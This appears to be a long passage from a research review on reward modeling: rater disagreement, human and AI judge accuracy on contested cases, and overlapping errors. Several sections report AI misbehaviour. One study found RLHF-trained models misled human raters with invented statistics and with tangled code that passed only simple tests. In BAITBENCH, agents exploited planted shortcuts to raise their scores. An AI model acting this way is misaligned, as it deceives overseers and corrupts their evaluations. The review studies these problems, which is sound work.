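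The correlation ρ allows for raters judging similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 in either direction counts as a significant preference. If the means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 13% will call a tie and 31% will significantly prefer each answer. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry formula would give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

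Training compares these predicted shares with the raters' actual votes. To find splits, the researchers looked for pairs with a small difference in means and large standard deviations. This raised the AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, without making preference predictions less accurate. For HelpSteer2 they also trained a model to predict the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5, and flagged answers likely to receive both 1s and 5s. Its AUROC was 0.648, which means that given one strongly diverging pair and one other pair, it would pick out the diverging one about 65% of the time. This is better than using margins, but a system that used it to set aside split cases would still make many mistakes.

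Learning the spread is difficult because comparisons alone do not fix its scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows why. In a model with normally distributed scores, the probability that A wins depends on the margin divided by the combined standard deviation. Double every mean and every standard deviation, and all the predictions stay the same. The proposed remedy is to label individual answers by whether they exceed a low and a high quality threshold. If an answer has probability q₁ of passing the low threshold τ₁ and q₂ of passing the high threshold τ₂, its standard deviation is

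$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A divisive answer passes the two thresholds with similar probabilities, which makes the denominator small and s large. (The fixed cut-offs between ties, slight preferences and significant preferences do a similar job in Zhang and colleagues' model.)

A model trained on MultiPref reached 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench with threshold labels and 73.2% without them. But the labels came from another reward model's scores, so part of the gain may come from that model's ability to identify good answers. RewardBench accuracy is also weak evidence about whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement.

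### Ensembles that vote like people

Halpern and colleagues use several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking of answers. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if its votes on each pair of answers match the split among people. When 70% of raters prefer answer A, models with 70% of the voting weight should score A higher. The ensemble's calibration error is the squared difference between those two shares, averaged over all pairs.

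Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and known vote shares. An approximately calibrated ensemble needs far fewer models than there are raters. For an average error of ε, a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough. The team trains the first model on the raters' vote shares and each later model on the remaining error, and adjusts all the voting weights after each addition.

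The researchers compared these ensembles with the best possible single model that casts one vote per pair. On a 60–40 split, such a model votes entirely for the majority answer, so its error is 0.4², or 0.16. Ensembles of only two to four reward models had less error than this limit on all four test datasets, one of which used scores from AI models in place of human raters. Improvement tapered off at around six models. The limit is easier to beat than it may sound, because a single Bradley-Terry model whose margin gives the majority answer a 60% chance would have no error on that pair if we counted its probability instead of its vote. The ensemble adds separate viewpoints, each of which can be used to train its own assistant.

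If the calibration works, the models in a calibrated ensemble disagree because people do, which is not necessarily true of an ordinary ensemble. Asking a judge for one correct verdict on those cases would discard the range of views the ensemble was calibrated to represent. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose a viewpoint, or picking a model at random with probability proportional to its weight. They add that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly sensitive issues, where matching public opinion is not the goal.

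### How much of the disagreement is carelessness?

All these methods assume that the votes reflect real preferences. The opposing view is that much of the disagreement comes from careless raters or vague instructions, and that modeling it faithfully would only preserve the mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that a small share of labels are wrong in some public preference datasets and nearly half in others. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. Cleanlab could also flag sincere minority preferences, so the higher estimates are weak evidence of error.

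In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues looked for labels that reasonable differences in values could not explain. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding racism, and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favored. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. When at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, human raters still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and 14–20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, depending on what they had to judge.

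The raters were not working from those 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. DeepSeek-V3, judging the same HH-RLHF pairs, disagreed with GPT-4o's consensus 15.6% of the time. A fair part of the human figure may therefore come from how GPT-4o applied the principles. Loose instructions probably explain some of the rest. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant.

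Raters also contradict themselves, which is harder to attribute to differing values. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score prompts for harm from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two prompts that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. The less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores on average, and removing them changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

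Inattention only partly explains inconsistent ratings, since Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency even among raters who passed attention checks. They suggest that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Other raters may have stable preferences but understand the task differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, and clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

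Models can partly predict disagreement from the text, which is the best evidence against pure carelessness, since random slips should be unpredictable. On hate speech, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human votes predicted disagreement with a correlation of 0.55. On HelpSteer2, however, the two models they trained this way had correlations of 0.003 and 0.020. Zhang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2 suggests that strong splits are somewhat predictable, but a weak pattern could also arise if tired raters make more mistakes on long answers. For chat answers, nobody has shown that most disagreement is principled, though the necklace and PostgreSQL examples make it hard to believe that carelessness explains nearly all of it.

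*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate the two by filtering out logically inconsistent labels and modeling the remaining disagreement. But it counts raters as disagreeing only when they prefer the same answer and differ over how good the answers are, which leaves out cases where they choose opposite winners.

A better way to separate them would be to have the same raters judge the pairs they disagreed on again, in a repeat test like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Raters who kept choosing opposite answers would either want different things or understand the task differently, and asking for their reasons could show which. Raters who changed their answers at random may have been careless or had no preference. A more careful judge could correct only the careless votes.

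## How accurate human raters are on cases the AI is unsure of

Many hard cases have a right answer, such as whether a sentence is true or a program works, so researchers can measure how often people find it. The most useful measurement comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which online workers checked facts in sentences written by Gemini, the company's chatbot. The researchers separately analyzed the sentences on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. They therefore identified contested cases by one AI checker's low confidence rather than by disagreement between reward models.

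### How the study worked

The prompts came from real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the chatbot was still called Bard. The team split the chatbot's answers into sentences and asked whether each was accurate. The paper's example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is the statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae.

Three people from a pool trained in fact-checking marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority vote became the gold label. The team dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought contained nothing to check, which left 1,918 sentences.

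The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Its verdict can change from one run to the next, so the team ran it 50 times on every sentence. A program discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The AI's final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached that verdict. For example, if 18 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.55. Confidence can't go below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts. It tracked the AI's actual accuracy fairly well.

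The team recruited 475 human raters through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies. Prolific screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web but had no AI help, and they rated about 25 sentences an hour. Each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average. A tied vote counted as "inaccurate", and a rater who answered "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong.

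### People did worse, and still overtook the AI

Over the whole set, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, the raters' majority on 80.6%, and a single rater on 75.1%. On 280 sentences, however, the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, meaning its runs split about 20 to 13 or more evenly.

| Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
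| The other 1,638 | 92.3% | 82.2% |

The last row follows from the other two by subtraction. The sentences the AI was unsure of were harder for people too, who were about 11 points less accurate on them than on the rest. But the AI's accuracy fell by 32 points, so people were more accurate than the AI on these sentences. Out of 280 sentences, the AI got about 169 right and the human majority about 200.

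Human raters were right more often than the AI they replaced, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But they were still wrong on about 80 of the 280 sentences, so their verdicts are a poor substitute for the correct answers.

In a later round of the study, single raters were right 67.3% of the time on the same 280 sentences, so even one person was more accurate than the AI. They were right on about 71% of the sentences the AI got right and about 61% of those it got wrong. Raters were therefore less accurate on the sentences that needed correcting, but 61% is still a large improvement, since the AI got all of those sentences wrong.

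The AI made roughly 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. A system that sent people only the sentences the AI was unsure of would therefore leave more than half of its errors uncorrected, however accurate the people were.

### Raters improved with practice

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, who had done more fact-checking by then, some of it for other teams. Single-rater accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% in the middle round to 74.1% on the 280 sentences the AI was unsure of. The majority vote was about 78% accurate on those 280 sentences, judging by the paper's figures for combined accuracy.

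It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from learning. The team drew on the same pool of raters but did not track individuals, so the weaker raters may have left. Raters may also have slowed down. They rated 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 in the last, though three of the four groups in the last round also had to spend time reading AI output. The improvement in the majority's accuracy is uncertain too, because the paper gives the first round's figure as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. In the last round it was 85.8%, a little below the AI's accuracy.

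The seven-point change matters whatever its cause, because it is most of the 11-point lead that the majority had over the AI on the unsure sentences. Any figure for human accuracy on contested cases describes a particular group of people at a particular time, so a developer who measures it once and relies on the number for a year may badly overestimate or underestimate the raters' accuracy.

### How far the result carries

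There are several reasons for caution before applying these numbers to cases where reward models disagree.

All 50 runs came from one model, so their disagreement reflects that model's uncertainty, not the differences between separately trained models. Reward models also compare whole answers, which may differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, and a rater who is good at checking one sentence may still be swayed by the rest of the answer. It seems plausible that people would judge factual disputes of this kind more accurately than reward models, which can't look anything up, but this study didn't test that.

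People also produced the gold labels. If the trained checkers and the Prolific workers share a popular misconception, both count as right and the AI counts as wrong, which would exaggerate the human lead. Random errors in the labels would shrink that lead by pulling both accuracies towards 50%. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and judged them very accurate, but the labels are probably least reliable on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure.

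People would probably lead the AI by somewhat less on new sentences. The team chose the 0.62 cut-off from a small group of values that gave the best combined accuracy on these same sentences, and did not confirm it on a separate set. This worry is limited, because cut-offs across a fairly wide range gave an improvement, and the new human ratings in the last round again beat the AI on the 280 sentences.

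Web search may matter most to the raters' accuracy. A careful non-expert can look up whether nitrogen feeds algae in two minutes, but can't settle by searching whether a proof has a gap or a 300-line program fails on rare inputs. The chatbot's sentences also weren't optimized for these raters' approval. In RLHF, answers often can't be checked by searching, and they often are optimized for approval, because training pushes a model towards whatever its graders approve.

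### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how that pressure affects raters. They trained two small language models further with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after that training. They did not select for uncertainty of any kind, so the study concerns how raters judge persuasive answers in general.

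In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a question with two possible answers, a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the model's argument for one answer. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The gold labels for the reading task came from people who had no time limit, and those for the programming task came from a much larger set of tests.

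| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, arguments that had convinced judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters did worse than chance in one setting and barely better in the others, while the models hardly became more accurate. The raters still made an effort, using their full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). But the wrong answers had become harder to catch. The trained reading model invented statistics that sounded relevant and kept its argument consistent, whereas the untrained one sometimes began by arguing for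 one answer and ended by arguing for the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests a student would think to write but failed others.

Later work has undercut part of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical story. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained under these conditions can only learn to make its answers sound right.

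Chandna and colleagues reran the general chat preferences setting, one of the three, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the shortened stories and the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

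The objection seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models this readily, but it weakens the measurements of the raters much less. The raters saw fluent arguments for wrong answers, with the passage in front of them and money at stake, and approved about two thirds of those answers. If contested cases reach a judge because a model has exploited a weakness in its reward models, the answers may be of this kind, in which case the 71.3% from Google DeepMind is too optimistic.

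### Experts on very hard questions

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts could do better under conditions meant to favor them. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in their fields and had AI research tools write long reports on questions the students had posed. Each student then chose the reports they felt most confident about checking. When choosing claims to check, the researchers favored those that were central to a report or that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful. They hid 143 claims with known answers among these. In 120 of the 143, they had planted an error modeled on the mistakes such tools make, such as a dropped qualifier or a cause swapped with its effect.

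Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. They made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the claims had no planted error, so they must have missed at least 33 of the 120 errors. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%, so the figure mostly shows how often specialists accept a false but plausible sentence and shouldn't be read as a measure of general competence. The known answers seem sound, since the experts confirmed 99.3% of them when the researchers revealed them afterwards.

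The same claims allow a comparison with AI. The first AI checker that the team tried, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was right on about 73% of them, 12 points better than the unaided experts. On the claims that this checker got wrong, the experts were right about 59% of the time, close to the 61% that Jain and colleagues' raters managed on the sentences their AI got wrong. (The experts later rose to 90.9% when they reviewed AI verdicts with reasons attached, a different task from judging alone.)

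Huang and colleagues also compared their AI checker's verdicts with labels from ExpertQA, an older dataset in which experts marked sentences from AI answers as correct or incorrect. The checker disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels they sampled. Of those 90 sentences, they set aside 14 that made no checkable claim and gave 30 of the rest to new experts, who saw neither verdict. The new experts agreed with the checker on 28. They could use AI tools while deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, but 28 out of 30 is too many for that to be the whole explanation.

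Answer keys written by experts can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, written by specialists to test the strongest AI models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had other specialists review the set. The reviewers passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many of the repairs concerned notation or the explanation rather than the answer. Among the questions that were repaired or unsettled, the reviewers found the official answer invalid in 36.8% of those in mathematics and 38.2% of those in biology and medicine. For most of those in physics, they could not tell whether the answer was valid.

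*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 202 of the exam's physics questions. AI answers to 98 of them had been graded as wrong. Experts reviewed those 98 and attributed 86 to faults in the benchmark, 8 to errors by the AI and 4 to grading mistakes. They also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in another expert-written set, on condensed matter theory. On problems this hard, a strong model's disagreement with the answer key is a reason to suspect the key, and accuracy measured against such a key may be far from the true figure.

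Experts look more reliable in chemistry. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the research papers behind them and averaged 73.3%. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, got 140 questions wrong, and on 125 of those at least five of the eight chemists were right. The chemists as a group could therefore have corrected most of the model's mistakes. But this comparison selects questions by whether the model was wrong, not by whether it was unsure, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have known in advance which questions to send to the chemists.

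Some expert tasks have no settled standard for the right answer. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded an AI's claims about measurements on quantum devices and gave exactly the same score to only 45% of 53 claims. Where two scores differ, at most one can be exactly right, so the pair's average accuracy couldn't exceed about 73%. On one claim, both experts thought the data were too poor to support the AI's analysis, but one marked the claim wrong and the other marked it partly correct.

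### What time, expertise and pay change

Expertise in the question's own field makes the largest difference to raters' accuracy. GPQA is a set of difficult four-option science questions written to resist web searches. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that skilled people from outside the field scored 34% on it after spending more than half an hour per question with web access. Specialists scored 65%, and guessing would give 25%. In *ChemExplain*, one chemist reached 94.1% within his own domain, 21 points above the eight chemists' average across all the questions.

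Experts may judge well only within a narrow specialty. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers who trained language models with reinforcement learning to check a report on systems that retrieve documents before answering, and asked researchers who worked on those systems to check a report on reinforcement learning. Both groups would call themselves language model specialists, but they worked more slowly and made more mistakes outside their own area. Professors were often worse than students at catching fine details. Adding a second expert helped less than one might hope, because a checker slightly outside the field tended to defer to the one inside it, which raised agreement but not accuracy.

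More time helps when raters have access to what they need to reach a verdict. Wen and colleagues' raters got reading questions wrong about 40% of the time, even before the extra training, while the people who produced the gold labels had answered the same questions without a time limit. But the GPQA result shows that half an hour and a search engine don't replace knowledge of the field. For the longest tasks, checking everything becomes impractical. A single claim in Huang and colleagues' reports could take hours to check, a report could contain hundreds of claims, and raters' attention faded over a long session.

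Paying raters for accuracy has done little by itself. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if they got at least 80% right. Accuracy on the 280 unsure sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Wen and colleagues paid double for a correct verdict in the reading task, and Huang and colleagues paid experts about $30 an hour but withheld part of it if they failed the hidden checks. Raters in both studies still missed many errors, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge or time to do better.

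## How accurate AI judges are on hard cases, and whether they repeat the same errors

AI judges have improved quickly on hard cases that have a checkable answer. Much of the evidence comes from *JudgeBench* (2025), which tests whether a judge can pick the correct one of two answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built the test by having GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, answer difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, mathematics and programming problems several times each. They kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The 350 pairs are therefore hard in the sense that one model answered the questions inconsistently, and reward models played no part in choosing them.

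Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and was marked wrong on that pair if it changed its choice. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one with arbitrary but consistent preferences would score 50%.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked only for its choice | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, writing its own answer first | 56.6% |
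| Five leading reward models | 59.4–64.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, set to reason at length | 80.9% |

Reward models score each answer separately, so the order can't change their choice, and they would get 50% by guessing. The rule was harsher on the AI judges, but o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, still beat the best reward model by 17 points. It got all 42 coding pairs right, while the reward models got only 50–55% right. o3-mini would have been a good replacement for those reward models, but GPT-4o would have been a poor one.

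These scores are now mostly out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% in Norman and colleagues' tests, so few of the pairs are still hard for the best judges. Smaller judges have improved too. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter judge, trained specifically to compare answers, that scored 88.3% on a smaller subset of JudgeBench. It also scored 86.4% on the hard section of RM-Bench, where Xu and colleagues reported 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

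Tan and colleagues also had some of the judges solve the questions themselves. Overall, accuracy at judging was related to accuracy at solving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The gap varied by subject. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was better at judging answers to mathematics problems (75.0%) than at solving the problems (58.9%). Outside mathematics, a judge probably adds little on a question it couldn't have answered itself.

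Models also have trouble judging their own answers. When the team built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while the other four judges lost between 1 and 7 points. A judge closely related to the assistant being trained may therefore be less accurate than it was on the benchmark.

### Cases on which AI judges disagree

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of AI judges on cases where several reward models pick different winners, using gold labels reliable enough to score the verdicts. Wang and colleagues came close with GPT-4 and ten reward models, but they sorted cases by the mean margin rather than by disagreement between the models, and they compared GPT-4 with human labels they distrusted. A few studies have instead looked at cases where AI judges disagreed with each other, and had people settle them.

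In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested judges on citations from a long report on 25 topics. They put errors into about 60% of the report's claims, then asked the judges whether each claim's source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For example, one altered claim says that a Taylor series is a finite sum, and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

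Each of the report's 624 claims required two decisions, one on relevance and one on support, for a total of 1,248. Six AI judges labeled them all and disagreed on 378, and a human reviewer decided the final label for each of those. Individual judges matched the reviewer on 38% to 85% of the disputed relevance decisions and 43% to 67% of the disputed support decisions. These are poor results for yes-or-no questions, partly because the instructions were ambiguous. Under the relevance prompt, judges had to decide whether the source provides supporting information for the claim, which overlaps with the question about support. A judge that took this literally would reject the calculus textbook as irrelevant, which would count as an error because the reviewer labeled it relevant. Clearer instructions might have settled many of the disputes.

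The researchers then compared eight judges, two of which were also among the original six. They scored each judge by F1, which is high when a judge passes most of the good citations and few of the bad ones. A perfect score is 1. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest over the full set (0.750) and GPT-5.4-mini came sixth (0.671). On the disputed decisions, GPT-5.4-mini came first (0.780) and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672.

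This reshuffle is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 115 of the disputed decisions concerned support, and the eight judges were statistically indistinguishable even on the full set. F1 also tends to rise when more of the citations deserve to pass, so a higher score on the disputed subset need not mean better judging. The relevance results are clearer. GPT-5-mini remained the best judge, but its score dropped from 0.908 on the full set to 0.832 on the disputed subset, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.700 to 0.420. A developer would learn little from a judge's overall score about how it handles disputed cases. The study didn't test a reward model, so it doesn't show whether any of these judges would beat one.

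*BAITBENCH* (2026) contains a much smaller check. Prasad, Anto and colleagues gave AI agents machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score without solving the problem. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then decided whether each agent had cheated. They agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. People labeled 31 of the runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. This sample favored difficult runs, especially those where the judges disagreed. After the researchers set aside unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25, or 76%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 90%, but the result suggests that judges who agree on 93.6% of runs can be much less accurate on the difficult ones.

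People may find the same cases difficult. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), Nguyen, Hu and colleagues collected riddles from 62 communities and had native speakers grade AI models' answers. In one riddle, models had to give the name of the German 9/11. In German date order, this means 9 November, which Germans call the *Schicksalstag*, or day of fate. The answer "9. November" identifies the right day but doesn't give its name, and the human grader marked it wrong.

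The researchers also had two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, grade the answers. Among 4,018 answers with two human grades each, the human graders disagreed about correctness in 27% of the cases where the AI judges disagreed and about 3% of the rest, an 8.4-fold difference. Disagreement between the AI judges therefore helped to find answers that people also found hard to grade. In Zhang and colleagues' test, small reward model margins did not help to find the chat comparisons that people found hard, though grading an answer against a reference is a different task from choosing the answer you prefer.

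The other 73% of answers matter more for a system that passes disputed cases to people. The two people agreed on those answers, so a human verdict could usually settle a dispute between the AI judges.

### When an AI judge seems to beat people

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI judges can look better than people on split cases because of how researchers select the cases.

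They reanalyzed several datasets about software, including one in which three raters scored summaries of computer code from 1 to 5. On summaries where all three gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo agreed moderately well with the raters' median score, at 0.41 to 0.45. Human raters hardly agreed with one another at all. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa and treats a near miss on the scale as less serious than a wide one.)

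But the researchers had picked these summaries because the three raters disagreed, so those raters were bound to show low agreement. GPT-4-turbo's scores played no part in the selection, which gave it an advantage that any outsider, including another person, would have had. He and colleagues tested this by treating one human rater as the outsider and selecting the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human outsider led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same test, so the human was, if anything, the better judge.

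In a similar test on another dataset, newer AI judges matched a human panel's ratings of disputed cases about as closely as a typical panel member did. Six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for changes to their code. On the half of the notes where the ratings were furthest apart, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 to 0.56 for agreement with the panel's median, while people scored 0.57 for agreement with the median of the other five. Over all the notes, the models scored 0.60 to 0.64 and people 0.78. These scores don't measure accuracy, since the notes may have no single correct rating.

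### Verdicts that change with order or wording

A judge with a real preference between two answers should keep it when their order is swapped. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues tested this on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version. Scores from a reward model confirmed that the answers were closer in quality in the hard version, so these pairs resemble contested cases with small margins. But the researchers did not select individual pairs by margin, and they used only one reward model.

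Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs. Across all the judges, verdicts were inconsistent about three times as often when the answers were close. Weak judges were far less consistent. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of a separate sample of 1,120 pairs.

Verdicts that change with the order of the responses limit a judge's accuracy. If order alone decides a quarter of a judge's verdicts, and it judges each pair once in random order, it will be right on about half of that quarter. Its overall accuracy can therefore be at most 87.5%, ignoring ties. Having it judge each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments but shows which verdicts depended on the order.

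People were inconsistent too, on 33.2% of pairs in the complex tasks, which is more often than the best AI judges. In a separate timing test, 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes for each hard comparison and 7.3 minutes for each easy one.

Feng and colleagues think judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers, even when the question is the same. Having a judge write down its criteria before comparing the answers reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, which fits this explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

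Changes in wording can also alter verdicts, even when the items are mostly easy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares base, short and long versions of a judging setup. With the long version, GPT-5.5 changed 2.0% of its verdicts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 18.1% and its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 82.3%. One would expect more changes on close pairs, which these were not.

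### Why a second opinion needs different errors

A judge corrects a reward model only where the reward model is wrong and the judge is right. You can't tell how often this happens from their separate accuracies. Suppose a reward model is right on 60 of 100 contested cases with two possible answers, and a judge is right on 70. The first number in each cell below applies if their errors are independent, and the second applies if they mostly make errors on the same cases.

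| | Reward model right | Reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 42 → 58 | 28 → 12 |
| Judge wrong | 18 → 2 | 12 → 28 |

If the judge's verdict simply replaces the reward model's, 70 cases come out right whether their errors are independent or overlap. With independent errors, the judge corrects 28 of the reward model's mistakes but gets 18 cases wrong that the reward model had right. With overlapping errors, those numbers fall to 12 and 2.

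The overlap matters when a developer combines the two verdicts in the hope of doing better than the judge alone. A perfect rule for choosing which verdict to trust would get 88 cases right if the errors were independent, but only 72 if they overlapped. The overlap also affects how far agreement between the verdicts can be trusted. A person who checked only the cases where the verdicts differed would miss 12 errors if the errors were independent and 28 if they overlapped.

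The *BAITBENCH* check gives a real table of this kind, but it covers only 25 cases. The two judges agreed on 23 of them and were right on 18 of those. Since each judge was right on 19 cases overall, they shared five errors and each made one that the other didn't. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have shared between one and two errors on average. Replacing either judge with the other would have corrected one error and introduced another.

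The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors. Some came from leniency towards strong models, as both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. The judges were also too strict about valid answers that differed from the reference. Each rejected 25–29% of these, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had labeled simply as correct. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines how shared errors limit what a panel of judges can add.

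People's errors may overlap less with an AI's than another AI's errors do. In Jain and colleagues' study, single raters were about ten percentage points less accurate on the doubtful sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong than on those it got right. There would be no gap if the errors were independent, and this gap was small, so the overlap was modest. A person could therefore be a more useful check on an AI than a second AI that is more accurate overall.

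### Do classifiers and language models make different mistakes?

AI judges usually reason in words and reward models don't, so the two might fail on different cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this idea in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using two classifiers closely related to reward models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Each classifier takes a text and a list of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, with no written explanation.

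The researchers compared both with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five judged the same 5,003 items, each consisting of a text and one criterion, such as the grammar of a learner's essay. The items came from seven benchmarks with human labels and formed nine sets, or panels. Two panels covered chemistry answers and health advice, and used yes-or-no criteria. The other seven covered essays, dialogues and answers to general questions, and mostly used graded scales.

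To measure shared errors, the researchers took the 12 errors that Jev made most confidently on each of the seven graded panels. The three language models each judged these 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

Some repetition would occur by chance, especially if every judge tended to give low scores. To estimate how much, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. From these rates, they predicted that 50.3% of the errors would be repeated. The language models repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with a predicted 47.9%. Having the language models reason at greater length did not reduce their overlap with Jev.

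The 96.0% describes cases that a routing system would not normally send to the language model, because it keeps the classifier's verdict unless the classifier's confidence is low. On every graded panel, repetition was most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, so it must be less common among the doubtful ones. The figure mainly shows that a second opinion would rarely have revealed a confident error.

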